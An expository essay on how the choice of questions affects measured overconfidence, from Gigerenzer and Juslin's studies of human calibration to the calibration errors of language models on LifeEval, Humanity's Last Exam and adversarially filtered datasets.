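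Gigerenzer and colleagues suspected instead that the overconfidence came from how the questions were chosen. They found no study of confidence in knowledge that had defined a population of questions and sampled from it at random. People who write general-knowledge tests want to find the limits of what others know, so they choose questions that are fairly hard and sometimes misleading. "Which city is farther north, New York or Rome?" is a likely quiz question. Almost everyone answers New York, but Rome is farther north. The same question about Berlin and Rome is much less likely to appear.

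### How good cues produce wrong answers

The theory that Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed describes what happens when someone has to say which of two German cities has more inhabitants:

1. The person first tries to remember. Someone who knows that Heidelberg has fewer than 200,000 inhabitants and Bonn more than 290,000 answers "Bonn" with 100% confidence.
2. If memory fails, the person thinks of a class to which both cities belong, such as all cities in Germany, and looks for cues that go with size in that class, starting with the most reliable. Examples are having a football team in the top national league and being a state capital.
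3. A cue is usable only if the person knows that one city has the feature and the other lacks it. Otherwise the person tries the next cue.
4. The first usable cue decides the answer, and its reliability becomes the person's confidence. Someone who finds no usable cue guesses, with a confidence of 50%.

Researchers can measure how reliable a cue is. Gigerenzer and colleagues checked every pair of West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants in which only one city had a team in the top league in 1988/89. The city with the team was larger in 91% of the pairs.

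If 100 such pairs are drawn at random, a person who knows which cities have teams and has learned how well a team predicts size will choose the city with the team each time, with 91% confidence. They will get about 91 pairs right, so their overconfidence is about zero. Now suppose a quiz writer finds the nine exceptions more interesting and includes all nine, but only nine of the other pairs. The person uses the same cue with the same confidence and gets 9 out of 18 right, which is 50% accuracy and 41 points of overconfidence.

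The quiz writer knows the true populations and picks pairs where they are surprising, but nothing in the question reveals this to the person answering. This produces overconfidence by the same arithmetic as when a benchmark builder removes questions that were answered correctly, although the quiz writer has not looked at anyone's answers. A writer who avoided surprises would produce underconfidence instead.

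The argument assumes that people have learned roughly how reliable the cues are, which Gigerenzer and colleagues call a bold assumption, and that experimenters picked too many exceptions. Random sampling tests the first assumption, because if it is false, people should be miscalibrated on random questions too.

Besides raising average overconfidence, selecting misleading questions can reverse the relation between confidence and accuracy. In *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, Koriat (2018) analysed 16 experiments with two-choice questions. People were more confident in right answers than in wrong ones on questions that most people got right, but more confident in wrong answers on questions that most people got wrong. A test with enough questions like the New York and Rome one could therefore show higher confidence going with lower accuracy, even for people whose confidence is usually informative.

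### Random city pairs against selected questions

In their first experiment, Gigerenzer and colleagues drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and paired each with every other, which gave 300 questions. The selected set was 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. Eighty students at the University of Konstanz answered both sets. A second experiment used 97 new students and a fresh draw of 21 cities, which made 210 pairs.

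| Set | Questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, random city pairs | 300 | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 points |
| Experiment 1, selected questions | 50 | 52.9% | 66.7% | 13.8 points |
| Experiment 2, random city pairs | 210 | 75.3% | 78.1% | 2.8 points |
| Experiment 2, selected questions | 50 | 56.2% | 71.6% | 15.4 points |

In the first experiment, when students said they were 100% certain, they were right 90.8% of the time on the city pairs and 72.4% on the selected questions. Warning half of the students that most people overestimate their knowledge made no difference to their confidence. Offering a prize for the best performance increased overconfidence by an average of 3.6 points, much less than changing the questions did.

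In the average of −0.9, errors in opposite directions offset each other. On the random pairs, students were underconfident at the lower end of the scale and overconfident at the top. In the second experiment, 60 of the 97 students were still overconfident on the random pairs, compared with 92 on the selected questions. Those who could give any confidence from 0% to 100% were still overconfident on the random pairs by an average of 3.7 points, three times the standard error. The samples of cities were also small. In a set of 25 cities, each city appears in 24 questions, so a single unusual one can shift the result.

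The students also estimated how many of each block of 50 questions they had answered correctly. On the selected questions in the first experiment, these estimates were only about one too low, although their confidence in individual answers was almost 14 percentage points too high. On the city pairs, where their confidence was accurate, they underestimated their score by about nine. Gigerenzer and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They argue that students judge a single answer by what they know about cities, but estimate their total score by what they know about quizzes, which often include tricky questions. A student can therefore be fairly sure of each answer and still expect to get many wrong.

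The two sets of questions differed in subject as well as in how the researchers had chosen them. To rule out an effect of subject, the researchers picked 50 of the 300 city pairs, each matched in difficulty to one of the 50 general-knowledge questions. Confidence and accuracy were related in almost the same way on this subset as on the general-knowledge questions, so subject did not explain the difference in calibration. However, the researchers had picked these pairs by how often students got them wrong, which is outcome selection. Well-calibrated people could look overconfident on such a subset, so the check does not show whether selection or difficulty caused the overconfidence.

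Peter Juslin, a Swedish psychologist, independently developed a similar theory. In a 1994 study, he examined how questions are chosen by having people pick almanac items informally, as an experimenter might. He concluded that this informal selection caused overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues later reported that both his study and the one by Gigerenzer and colleagues found almost no bias with randomly drawn items, at accuracies between 70% and 80%.

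### Were the random questions simply easier?

Critics mainly objected that the selected questions were harder. In the first Konstanz experiment, students got 72% of the random city pairs right but only 53% of the selected questions. People are usually overconfident on hard sets, so Griffin and Tversky argued in 1992 that the contrast in overconfidence "could be entirely due to the difficulty effect".

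*Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1992) summarises their own explanation for that effect, which is that people focus on how strongly evidence points one way and give too little thought to how reliable it is. For instance, a glowing letter of recommendation impresses them even if its writer is not very credible. If this explanation is right, people would be overconfident when evidence is strong but unreliable, and underconfident when it is weak but reliable.

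A coin that lands on one side 60% of the time shows the difference. Suppose someone has to say which side it favours, with no reason at first to prefer either. After three heads in three spins, the odds that it favours heads are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%. Ten heads in 17 spins give the same odds, since heads are again ahead by three. But a person who goes by the proportion of heads will be more confident after three out of three than after ten out of 17. According to Tversky, experiments that varied the proportion and the number of observations confirmed this pattern.

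Griffin and Tversky also asked people to compare American states on three topics. People were right 68% of the time on population, 51% on voting rates and 49% on education levels. Their confidence was higher than their accuracy, which Griffin and Tversky took as refuting the theory by Gigerenzer and colleagues. Several teams, including Brenner, Koehler, Liberman and Tversky (1996), then found overconfidence on hard questions, and many psychologists concluded that overconfidence was real after all.

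Juslin and colleagues object that tests this hard can hardly show anything but overconfidence. The confidence scale starts at 50%, so people who do no better than guessing can only be overconfident or perfectly calibrated. The same method could make people look underconfident if they were repeatedly given questions that nearly all of them get right. The criticism is fair, but people who were only guessing about education should have said 50%, and on average they said more.

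Other evidence suggests that difficulty cannot be the whole explanation. In a 1987 study by Ronis and Yates, people predicted the results of upcoming basketball games and answered general-knowledge questions. They did better on the general-knowledge questions but were more overconfident about them, the reverse of the hard-easy effect. Gigerenzer and colleagues note that experimenters could not have picked games that people would get wrong, because nobody knew the results yet. In a 1988 study by Keren, people identified letters shown for a shorter or longer time. They got 63.5% right with the short exposure and 77.2% with the long one, but overconfidence did not differ reliably from zero in either case. Another visual task in the same study produced considerable underconfidence, which the theory could not explain.

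Juslin and colleagues addressed the objection by reviewing studies that used two-choice general-knowledge questions. They found 95 data sets with selected questions and 35 with representative ones. They counted a set as representative if the researchers who created it had explicitly defined an environment and sampled from it at random. To compare hard sets of equal difficulty, they matched each representative set with an accuracy below 70% to all selected sets with the same accuracy to two decimal places.

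| Comparison | Questions | Data sets | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data sets | Selected | 95 | 64% | 9 points |
| All data sets | Representative | 35 | 72% | 1 point |
| Hard sets, matched for accuracy | Selected | 29 | 65% | 10 points |
| Hard sets, matched for accuracy | Representative | 12 | 65% | 5 points |

Across all data sets, mean confidence was 73% for both representative and selected questions. The theory predicts this because people use the same cues with the same confidence for both, but the selected questions contain more exceptions. Ignoring the direction of the error, the average bias was 3 points for representative questions and 10 for selected ones, so the near-zero average bias for representative questions did not come from large errors cancelling out between studies.

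The comparison between question sets matched for accuracy is better evidence against the difficulty objection. At 65% accuracy on both, people were twice as overconfident on the selected questions. The figures imply a mean confidence of about 75% on the selected sets and 70% on the representative ones. People were somewhat less confident when questions were hard for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of good cues, than when a good cue happened to mislead them, because then they had no sign that anything was wrong.

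But 5 points of overconfidence remained on the hard representative sets, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 2, so Griffin and Tversky were partly right that overconfidence returns when random questions are hard. The comparison covers only 12 representative data sets, and the studies differed in many other ways. Juslin and colleagues checked one of these differences, nationality, because many of the representative studies came from Sweden and many of the selected ones from the United States. They found the gap between selected and representative questions in both Swedish and non-Swedish data.

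Their classification probably understates the difference. They counted a study as selected whenever it did not describe random sampling, so some of those 95 data sets may have had ordinary questions. But Harvey (1997), in a review of the field, concluded that some overconfidence remains after representative sampling.

### How much could noise explain?

Part of that remainder may come from random error in the confidence people report. Earlier studies of how people revise their opinions found them too cautious, while studies of general knowledge found them overconfident. The first set of studies sorted judgements by their true probability, and the second by the probability people stated. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) showed in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* that random error can make the same judgements look too cautious when sorted the first way and overconfident when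 sorted the second.

In an invented example, a person answers 100 easier questions, with a 90% chance of getting each one right, and 100 harder ones, with a 60% chance for each. The person has an accurate sense of these chances but mixes them up in one report out of five, saying 60% instead of 90% or the reverse.

| Questions | Says 0.9 | Says 0.6 | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
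| 100 easier | 80 | 20 | 90% | 0.84 | −6 points |
| 100 harder | 20 | 80 | 60% | 0.66 | 6 points |
| All 200 | 100 | 100 | 75% | 0.75 | 0 points |

The rows for easier and harder questions show a hard-easy effect, although the person has no tendency to report too high or too low. A mistake can only raise the reported confidence on the harder questions and only lower it on the easier ones. When the same answers are sorted by stated confidence, the person looks overconfident at 0.9. Of the 100 answers at that level, 72 are correct answers to easier questions and 12 are correct answers to harder ones, so accuracy is 84%. By the same calculation, answers at 0.6 are right 66% of the time.

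Real confidence scales have the same property at their ends. Someone who is purely guessing should say 50%, the lowest option, so any error must be upwards. Juslin and colleagues estimated the size of such errors from almost 40,000 answers collected in their laboratory. These errors alone would produce about 6 points of overconfidence on a set where people get half the questions right, and 6 points of underconfidence on a set where they get every question right. Interpolating between these gives 2 or 3 points of overconfidence at 65% accuracy, about half of what remained on the hard representative sets.

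Chance error in the accuracy scores also adds to the hard-easy effect. Juslin and colleagues corrected 17 of their own representative data sets for both problems. Before the corrections, overconfidence was about 6 points lower for every 10 points of extra accuracy. Afterwards it was only 2 points lower, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. They warn that each correction depends on assumptions and that errors may accumulate when the corrections are combined.

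Question selection is a better explanation than noisy reports for why selected questions produced more overconfidence than representative ones at the same accuracy. If people's reports are equally noisy for both kinds of question, noise should produce about the same overconfidence.

Harvey objects that defenders of the noise account seem to mean something by "overconfidence" other than the phenomenon psychologists set out to explain. The objection has some merit, because anyone who relies on the person in the example will find that their stated 0.9 is right only 84% of the time, whatever the reason. But the remedy depends on the cause. Teaching this person to be less confident would make their average confidence too low, whereas reporting their confidence more carefully would remove the error.

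### What random sampling left in place

Almanac questions are a small part of what people have to judge. In *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Plous (1993) answers early critics who blamed the overconfidence findings on obscure and trivial questions. He cites experiments by Lee Ross and colleagues in which people predicted their own and others' behaviour. Across more than 10,000 judgements, they were overconfident by roughly 10 to 15 points. As with the basketball games, the events had not happened yet, so the researchers could not have chosen them by outcome. But they did choose which behaviour to ask about, and they may have favoured behaviour that is hard to predict.

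The form of the question made an even greater difference. In *Overconfidence*, Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999) ran three experiments with methods designed to separate real bias from statistical artefacts. They found little overconfidence when people answered two-choice questions, but pronounced overconfidence when people gave a range they thought would contain the right number. On the two-choice questions, overconfidence varied with the subject but not with the difficulty. Some people were consistently more overconfident than others.

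In a typical task of this kind, people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile. Moore and Healy report that such ranges contain the truth less than half the time, citing Klayman and colleagues and a 2004 study by Soll and Klayman, among others. A biased choice of questions could contribute to this, since surprising numbers are more likely to fall outside people's ranges. But if biased choice were the main cause of overconfidence in general, changing the answer format should not make so much difference.

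Noise has a larger effect when people give ranges than when they answer two-choice questions. Suppose a person's errors follow a bell curve and their ranges have the right width on average for 90% coverage, but half are 50% too narrow and half are 50% too wide. The narrow ranges then contain the truth 59% of the time and the wide ones 99%, which averages 79%. The average falls below 90% because narrowing a range loses more coverage than widening it by the same amount adds. Ranges centred in the wrong place lower the figure further. In a 1999 study, Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson attributed most of the difference in overconfidence between the two formats to how random error interacts with each. They also found a modest real bias, in which people start from their best guess and do not move far enough from it.

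Moore and Healy argue that psychologists have used the word "overconfidence" for three things that need not go together:

- *Overestimation* is thinking that one did better than one did, such as believing that one got five quiz questions right after getting three.
- *Overplacement* is wrongly thinking that one did better than other people.
- *Overprecision* is being too sure that one's belief is accurate, as when a 90% range is too narrow.

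By their count, about 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence examined overestimation, 5% overplacement and 31% overprecision. Most studies of overestimation asked for confidence in single answers, which doesn't separate it from overprecision, because a person who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur both overestimates the chance of having answered correctly and puts too much trust in a belief. Researchers can separate the two by asking people to estimate their score on a whole quiz and to say how sure they are of that estimate. A person who underestimates their score can still be too sure of the estimate.

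Moore and Healy explain the hard-easy effect in overestimation without assuming that people want to feel superior. After a quiz, people have only a rough idea of their own score and an even rougher one of other people's, so they rely partly on what they expected beforehand. Suppose everyone expected to get 5 out of 10 but got 2 because the quiz was hard. If people give their prior expectation a weight of 20% when judging themselves and 50% when judging others, they will estimate their own score at 2.6 and everyone else's at 3.5. They overestimate themselves and still think they did worse than others. On an easy quiz where everyone got 9, the same weights give 8.2 and 7, so people underestimate themselves and think they did better than others. The weights are invented, but experiments show this reversal between hard and easy tasks.

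Overprecision does not reverse in this way. Its size depends on how people are questioned, but Moore and Healy report that none of the variations researchers have tried reverses it. In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues asked people to spread probability over the possible values of a quantity. People's judgements roughly matched how much such quantities vary in the world, but left out their own uncertainty about where the values are centred. For example, a person might know how much March temperatures in a foreign city vary from day to day but have only a vague idea of their average, and still give a range just wide enough for the daily variation. Soll and colleagues found that people are aware of this kind of ignorance but do not know how to allow for it in the probabilities they give.

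## How much of language models' measured overconfidence comes from the choice of questions?

How overconfident a language model looks depends heavily on which questions it gets, as it does for people. Difficulty alone has a large effect, even on tests whose questions weren't selected because models got them wrong. The largest published calibration errors come from Humanity's Last Exam, whose builders did select questions that way. This selection could explain all of the measured error for some models on that exam, but probably not for the models used to filter the questions.

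### Hard tests without a failure filter

In analyses they had registered in advance, Michael and colleagues gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 six sets of questions and asked them how likely each answer was to be right. The models' mean confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%, so they were overconfident by 9 percentage points.

This average combines underconfidence on some datasets with overconfidence on others. On SciQ, which consists of science trivia questions, and SAT-EN, reading questions from an American college entrance test, every model except the smallest was consistently underconfident. On LSAT-AR, logic puzzles from the law-school admission test, accuracy was only 58.6% and the models tended to be overconfident. They were also overconfident on HaluEval, where they judged answers that the researchers supplied, about half of them deliberately false. Researchers who used only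 SciQ and SAT-EN would have reported that language models are underconfident.

Examiners wrote the LSAT and SAT questions for people, so this contrast does not depend on selecting questions that a language model had failed. The LSAT result is less certain than the others because the researchers kept only questions to which every model gave a usable response, which cut the set from 230 to 86. With 86 questions, luck alone can easily move one model's accuracy by 5 points, and the excluded questions may have differed from the rest.

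The sets also differ in subject and format, so the comparison can't show what difficulty does by itself.

### LifeEval: changing only the difficulty

To isolate difficulty, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, in which models guess the age at which a person will die and state their confidence that the guess is within a margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers then work out the real probability from the US Social Security Administration's life tables, which list the death rate at each age:

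P(death at age i) = (chance of living to age i) × (death rate at age i)

score = the sum of P(death at age i) over all ages i within the margin

Suppose, with invented figures, that 45% of people like the one described live to 84, and that 8% of those die before turning 85. Then 3.6% of the whole group die at 84. A guess of 85 with a one-year margin covers ages 84, 85 and 86. If the shares dying at 85 and 86 are similar, the guess scores about 11%.

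The researchers define a question's difficulty as one minus the score of the best possible guess. The best guesses would average 56.8% over the whole test. Most of the models came within 4 points of this, so the difficulty came almost entirely from the unpredictability of death rather than from gaps in the models' knowledge.

| Margin | Mean confidence | Real probability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
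| 1 year (hardest) | 34.2% | 9.6% | 24.6 points |
| 20 years (easiest) | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 points |

This is a hard-easy effect. In human studies, part of the effect can arise because the same chance errors make a question count as hard and lower the measured accuracy on it. That cannot happen here, because the researchers calculated difficulty from the life tables without looking at any model's answers. Random error in the stated probabilities may still contribute, because a model has much more room to err upwards than downwards when the true figure is 9.6%. Michael and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which confidence is a noisy signal that responds less to difficulty than accuracy does.

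The effect was much weaker in the five models sold as reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before answering, than in the six ordinary chat models:

| Models | Score | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, average | 54.2% | 53.5% | −0.7 points | 0.17 |
| Chat models, average | 52.8% | 66.5% | 13.7 points | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 54.4% | 57.2% | 2.8 points | 0.05 |
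| Claude Haiku 3 (chat) | 53.0% | 79.8% | 26.8 points | 1.00 |

The slope is how many points overconfidence rises for each extra point of difficulty. Accuracy falls by about one point for each point of difficulty, so the slope would be about 1 for a model that gave the same confidence whatever the margin, and 0 for a model whose confidence fell in step with its accuracy. Claude Haiku 3 hardly adjusted its confidence to the margin, while DeepSeek-R1 adjusted almost fully. The correlation between stated confidence and real probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others.

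Every LifeEval question states its margin, so the models could have allowed for it, and the 24.6 points are real overconfidence. But that figure is a bad estimate of the same models' overconfidence with wider margins. The exact figures also may not carry over to other subjects, because guessing lifespans is a narrow task and the models may have seen the life tables in training.

### Standard and hard benchmarks compared

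Comparisons between existing benchmarks are harder to interpret, because the hard ones were often built from questions that models had failed. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks in eight domains, each with a standard and a hard subset. The standard tasks come from BIG-Bench. The hard ones come from benchmarks at the limit of what models can do, including mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. One domain is labelled "known failures". If overconfidence differs between the two subsets, the difference could come from difficulty, selection by failure, or both.

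The study is more informative about what models' confidence ratings leave out. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other things, such as the effort the task took and its ability to do it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues then measured how well each rating separated right answers from wrong ones. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a random right answer has a better rating than a random wrong one.

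For most models, the effort or ability rating separated successes from failures better than confidence did. On the standard tasks, each model's best rating beat confidence by an average of 10.1 percentage points for proprietary models and 8.4 for open ones. On the hard tasks, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points. Choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results exaggerates these gains a little. But adding the effort rating to confidence also improved the prediction of failure, more than adding any other single rating did.

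The models' own answers contained signs of likely failure that their confidence did not fully reflect. If a model rates a task as laborious, usually fails such tasks and still reports high confidence, its overconfidence is a fault in the model, not a result of the choice of questions.

### How the builders of Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions selected because AI models got them wrong. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, built it with nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in *Nature*, describes the exam. The two organisations offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship for anyone whose question they accepted.

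1. *Test against models.* A contributor wrote a question with a short, checkable answer and ran it on several models. For questions with images, these were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. For text-only questions, o1-mini and o1-preview joined them.
2. *Keep the failures.* A question that required an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, one model could be right, to allow for a lucky guess. The builders logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.
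3. *Review and refine.* One to three reviewers with graduate degrees scored each question and suggested improvements. This left about 6,000 candidates.
4. *Approve.* Organisers and expert reviewers picked the final questions and put some of them in a private set, so that they could later check whether models had simply learned the public ones.
5. *Clean up.* After the release, the builders removed questions with errors that the public had reported, as well as questions that a web search answered easily. They replaced some of these from a reserve, and the public exam now has 2,500 questions.

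The builders also selected questions partly by outcome during the cleaning step. They looked for searchable questions among those that a model answered correctly with a search tool but incorrectly without one, then checked these by hand.

About 41% of the final questions are in mathematics, 24% are multiple-choice and 14% include an image. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail region supports. Another requires translating a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone.

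### Scores and calibration errors

In the evaluation, the builders told each model to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Another model, o3-mini, compared the answer with the answer key and extracted the confidence. The builders told o3-mini to record 100% if the response gave no confidence, which would inflate the error of any model that often omitted one.

The table combines the results published in *Nature* with results for newer models from a May 2026 copy of Phan and colleagues' public leaderboard. The last column gives the range in which each model's mean confidence must lie, calculated from the other two figures.

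| Model | Used as a filter? | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% | 89% | 82–92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% | 84% | 75–88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% | 88% | 82–93% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% | 83% | 77–91% |
| DeepSeek R1 (text-only questions) | No | 8.5% | 73% | 62–82% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No | 7.8% | 75% | 64–83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 21.6% | 72% | 73–94% |
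| GPT-5 | No | 25.3% | 50% | 50–75% |
| Kimi K2.5 | No | 24.4% | 67% | 69–91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 36.2% | 47% | 58–83% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | No | 44.3% | 38% | 59–82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | No | 46.4% | 51% | 72–97% |

The range follows from the definition of the RMS error, the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. A root-mean-square is never smaller than the plain average, so mean confidence is at most accuracy plus the RMS error. For GPT-4o, that is 2.7 + 89, or about 92%. Each gap is between 0 and 1, so squaring it never makes it larger, and the average gap is at least the square of the RMS error. For GPT-4o, that square is 0.89², or about 0.79, and adding the accuracy gives a lower bound of about 82%. The lower bound assumes that the model was not underconfident in any bin, which is safest for models with very low accuracy.

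The four models used to filter the questions scored between 3% and 8% on an exam made almost entirely of questions they had already failed. Phan and colleagues attribute these scores to variation between runs and lucky guesses. They kept the questions that the models sometimes answered correctly, and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. Models that were not used for filtering also had large calibration errors. On the text-only questions, they measured 13.4% accuracy and an 80% calibration error for o3-mini at its high reasoning setting.

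Newer models have lower calibration errors partly because they are more accurate. If a model always stated 92% confidence, its error would fall by one percentage point for every point of accuracy it gained. At GPT-5's accuracy, such a model would have an error of about 67%. GPT-5's actual error was 50%, and it was also less confident than GPT-4o, with a mean confidence of at most 75% compared with at least 82%. The exam's builders list the newer models separately because developers could already have seen the public questions, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from that exposure.

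By late November 2026, the best result on Scale AI's leaderboard for Phan and colleagues' exam was 54.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 39%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 46.1%, but the leaderboard listed no calibration error for it. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* covers only the exam's 2,158 text-only questions and reports only accuracy. In August 2026 it listed Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%.

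The builders also maintain HLE-Rolling, an edition they keep revising. In the September 2026 version, they replaced some easy questions with harder ones they had held back. The same model could therefore score lower on this edition than on the original.

### Could a calibrated model have produced these errors?

If a model is calibrated on a pool of questions, its mean confidence on the ones it failed can be at most 1 − q, where q is the share of the pool that those questions make up. Treating the 70,000 attempts as the pool gives a limit for each stage of the selection:

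| Stage | Questions | Share of attempts (q) | Limit on mean confidence (1 − q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeated the models | 13,000 | 18.6% | 81% |
| Candidates after the first review | 6,000 | 8.6% | 91% |
| Public exam | 2,500 | 3.6% | 96% |

The builders measured confidence on the public exam, so the 96% limit applies, and none of the four filtering models exceeds it. If the reviewers' choices were unrelated to the models' confidence, confidence on the public questions would be typical of all 13,000, and the 81% limit would apply instead. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both with a mean confidence of at least 82%, would then be just over the limit.

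A rough calculation with the discarded attempts shows a clearer difference between old and new models. It assumes that the public questions are typical of the 13,000, and that a model would have been as confident on the other 57,000 attempts as on the exam. To be calibrated over all 70,000, GPT-4o would have needed an accuracy of at least 82%, or about 57,300 right answers. At 2.7% accuracy, it would have got about 350 of the 13,000 right, so it would have had to answer practically all of the 57,000 discarded attempts correctly. That is hard to believe, because the discarded attempts must include many that o1 got right and GPT-4o got wrong. Contributors had to give up a question with an exact answer as soon as any one model got it right.

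For selection alone to explain all of GPT-5's 50% calibration error, by the same calculation, GPT-5 would have to get between 56% and 87% of the discarded attempts right. This is quite plausible for a newer model, since at least one of the older models had already answered each of them correctly. GPT-4o, however, was probably overconfident on the attempts as well as on the exam. Both results assume that the model was as confident on the discarded attempts as on the exam. If GPT-5 was more confident on the discarded attempts, as one would expect if they were easier for it, it would have needed to get more of them right.

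Neither the limit nor this calculation can settle the matter, partly because several attempts could involve the same question. A contributor whose question failed to defeat the models could change it and try again, and each try would count as an attempt. If questions took two attempts on average, the pool would contain 35,000 questions, and the limits would fall to 63% for the 13,000 and 93% for the public exam, which would strengthen the evidence of overconfidence. But repeated tries give a model more chances to fail by bad luck on a question that it usually answers correctly. Such bad luck seems to have been rare, because the filtering models would have recovered much more than 3% to 8% of their accuracy on the exam if it had caused many of their failures.

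The attempts are also an unusual sample of questions. Contributors were trying to defeat the models and stood to win money if they succeeded, so they had good reason to look for questions on which plausible reasoning leads to a wrong answer, such as whether New York or Rome is farther north. A model could be overconfident on all 70,000 attempts and still be calibrated on questions that people ask because they want to know the answer.

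Finally, the reviewers selected again from the 13,000 questions, by quality, using a rubric in which Phan and colleagues instruct them to discard exact-answer questions that a model got right. They preferred precise questions with a single clear answer, and models may be more confident on those than on muddled ones. They also helped contributors rewrite questions, but the proof of the limit allows only for removing them. Some of the recorded answers are also wrong, so a few confident answers that counted as errors were correct.

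### Should a model recognise questions that are beyond it?

Phan and colleagues argue that models with low accuracy on their exam should also have low confidence. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* states that models should be calibrated on the exam, "recognizing their uncertainty rather than confidently provide incorrect answers". On the leaderboard page, Phan and colleagues describe calibration errors above 80% together with accuracy below 10% as strong evidence of confabulation, which means making up an answer and presenting it as fact.

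There is a good case for this view, because many of the questions look difficult. Most people who read the question about the hummingbird's tail would know at once that they could not answer it, and would say so. If a model can tell from the wording that it usually fails such questions, it should lower its confidence, and users who ask specialist questions need it to do so. In that case, the filter selected questions partly by features the model can see, and a good forecaster stays calibrated when questions are selected by such features.

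But a question can look specialised and still be within a model's ability. The same contributors, competing for the same prizes, presumably wrote many of the 57,000 discarded attempts in the same style, and at least one model answered each of those correctly. A model that assigned low confidence to every question about anatomy or ancient scripts would have been underconfident on many of them. It could be expected to rate the 2,500 retained questions as harder only if they look different from the discarded ones, which the public release does not include.

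A well-calibrated model's average confidence need not be similar to its accuracy on questions chosen because the model got them wrong, so Phan and colleagues' statement that the two should be similar on a benchmark is too general.

Several models tested on both LifeEval and the exam were far better calibrated on LifeEval. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had expected calibration errors of 3.1% and 2.5% on LifeEval, and RMS calibration errors of 73% and 72% on the exam. The difference between the two measures is too small to explain this gap. With a one-year margin on LifeEval, the 11 models averaged 34% confidence at about 10% accuracy. On the exam, DeepSeek-R1 had similar accuracy, 8.5%, but a mean confidence of at least 62%. Juslin and colleagues found a similar pattern in people, who were more overconfident on selected questions than on representative ones of equal difficulty. Each LifeEval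 question includes the width of the margin, whereas an exam question contains at best indirect signs that the model will fail. But the tasks differ in so many other ways that the comparison does not isolate the effect of selection.

Differences between models on the exam are better evidence that the questions do not determine the whole error. On the November leaderboard, the second-place model had 46.5% accuracy and a calibration error of 20%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered the same questions with practically the same accuracy, 46.4%, but had a calibration error of 51%. The second-place model's mean confidence was at most 67%, while Gemini's was at least 72% unless Gemini was underconfident on part of the exam. Models can evidently be less confident on these questions without being less accurate.

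However, a low error on the exam does not show that a model gives lower confidence on hard questions than on easy ones. A model with 46.5% accuracy that gave 50% confidence to every answer would have an average gap of only 3.5 points between confidence and accuracy, but it would be badly underconfident on SciQ, where most models already give too little confidence. A developer who trained a model only to lower its error on the exam could get this result, and would make the model's confidence less useful on easy questions. To rule out low confidence on every question, one would have to test the same model on a mix of easy and hard questions and see whether its confidence falls only on the hard ones.

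### Training on adversarial questions

Training a model on filtered questions can make it overconfident even on unfiltered ones, whereas filtering a test changes only what researchers measure. Margaret Li and Julian Michael investigated this effect of training in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data* (2022), using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

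They expected adversarial writing to leave either too many or too few ambiguous examples in the training data. People who look for sentences on which they disagree with a model may find many whose label is open to dispute. If the dataset's builders then keep only sentences whose label several people agree on, they may remove too many ambiguous ones. A model trained on the rest would see few cases where reasonable people give different answers, and might learn to always be sure of its answer.

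Li and Michael found no clear difference in accuracy between models trained on adversarial data and models trained on ordinary data. But the model trained only on adversarial data was considerably more overconfident and worse calibrated, especially on ambiguous inputs. Training on both kinds of data reduced the problem.

Developers can also train a model on one set of adversarial questions and test it on another. A high calibration error on the test would then include both real overconfidence from training and apparent overconfidence from the selection of test questions.

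## Do wrong answer keys pile up in filtered benchmarks?

Some questions stay in a filtered benchmark only because their answer key is wrong. If the key lists B but the right answer is C, an adversary model that answers C is marked wrong, and the filter keeps the question. A question with a correct key stays only if the model gets it wrong, which happens less often as models improve. Wrong keys therefore make up a larger share of the filtered benchmark than of the original pool, and that share grows as the adversary model gets stronger.

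Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 questions in a pool have a wrong key, and that the adversary fails all 30:

| Adversary's accuracy on the 970 sound questions | Sound questions kept | Wrong keys kept | Wrong keys as a share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 243 | 30 | 11% |
| 90% | 97 | 30 | 24% |
| 97% | 29 | 30 | 51% |

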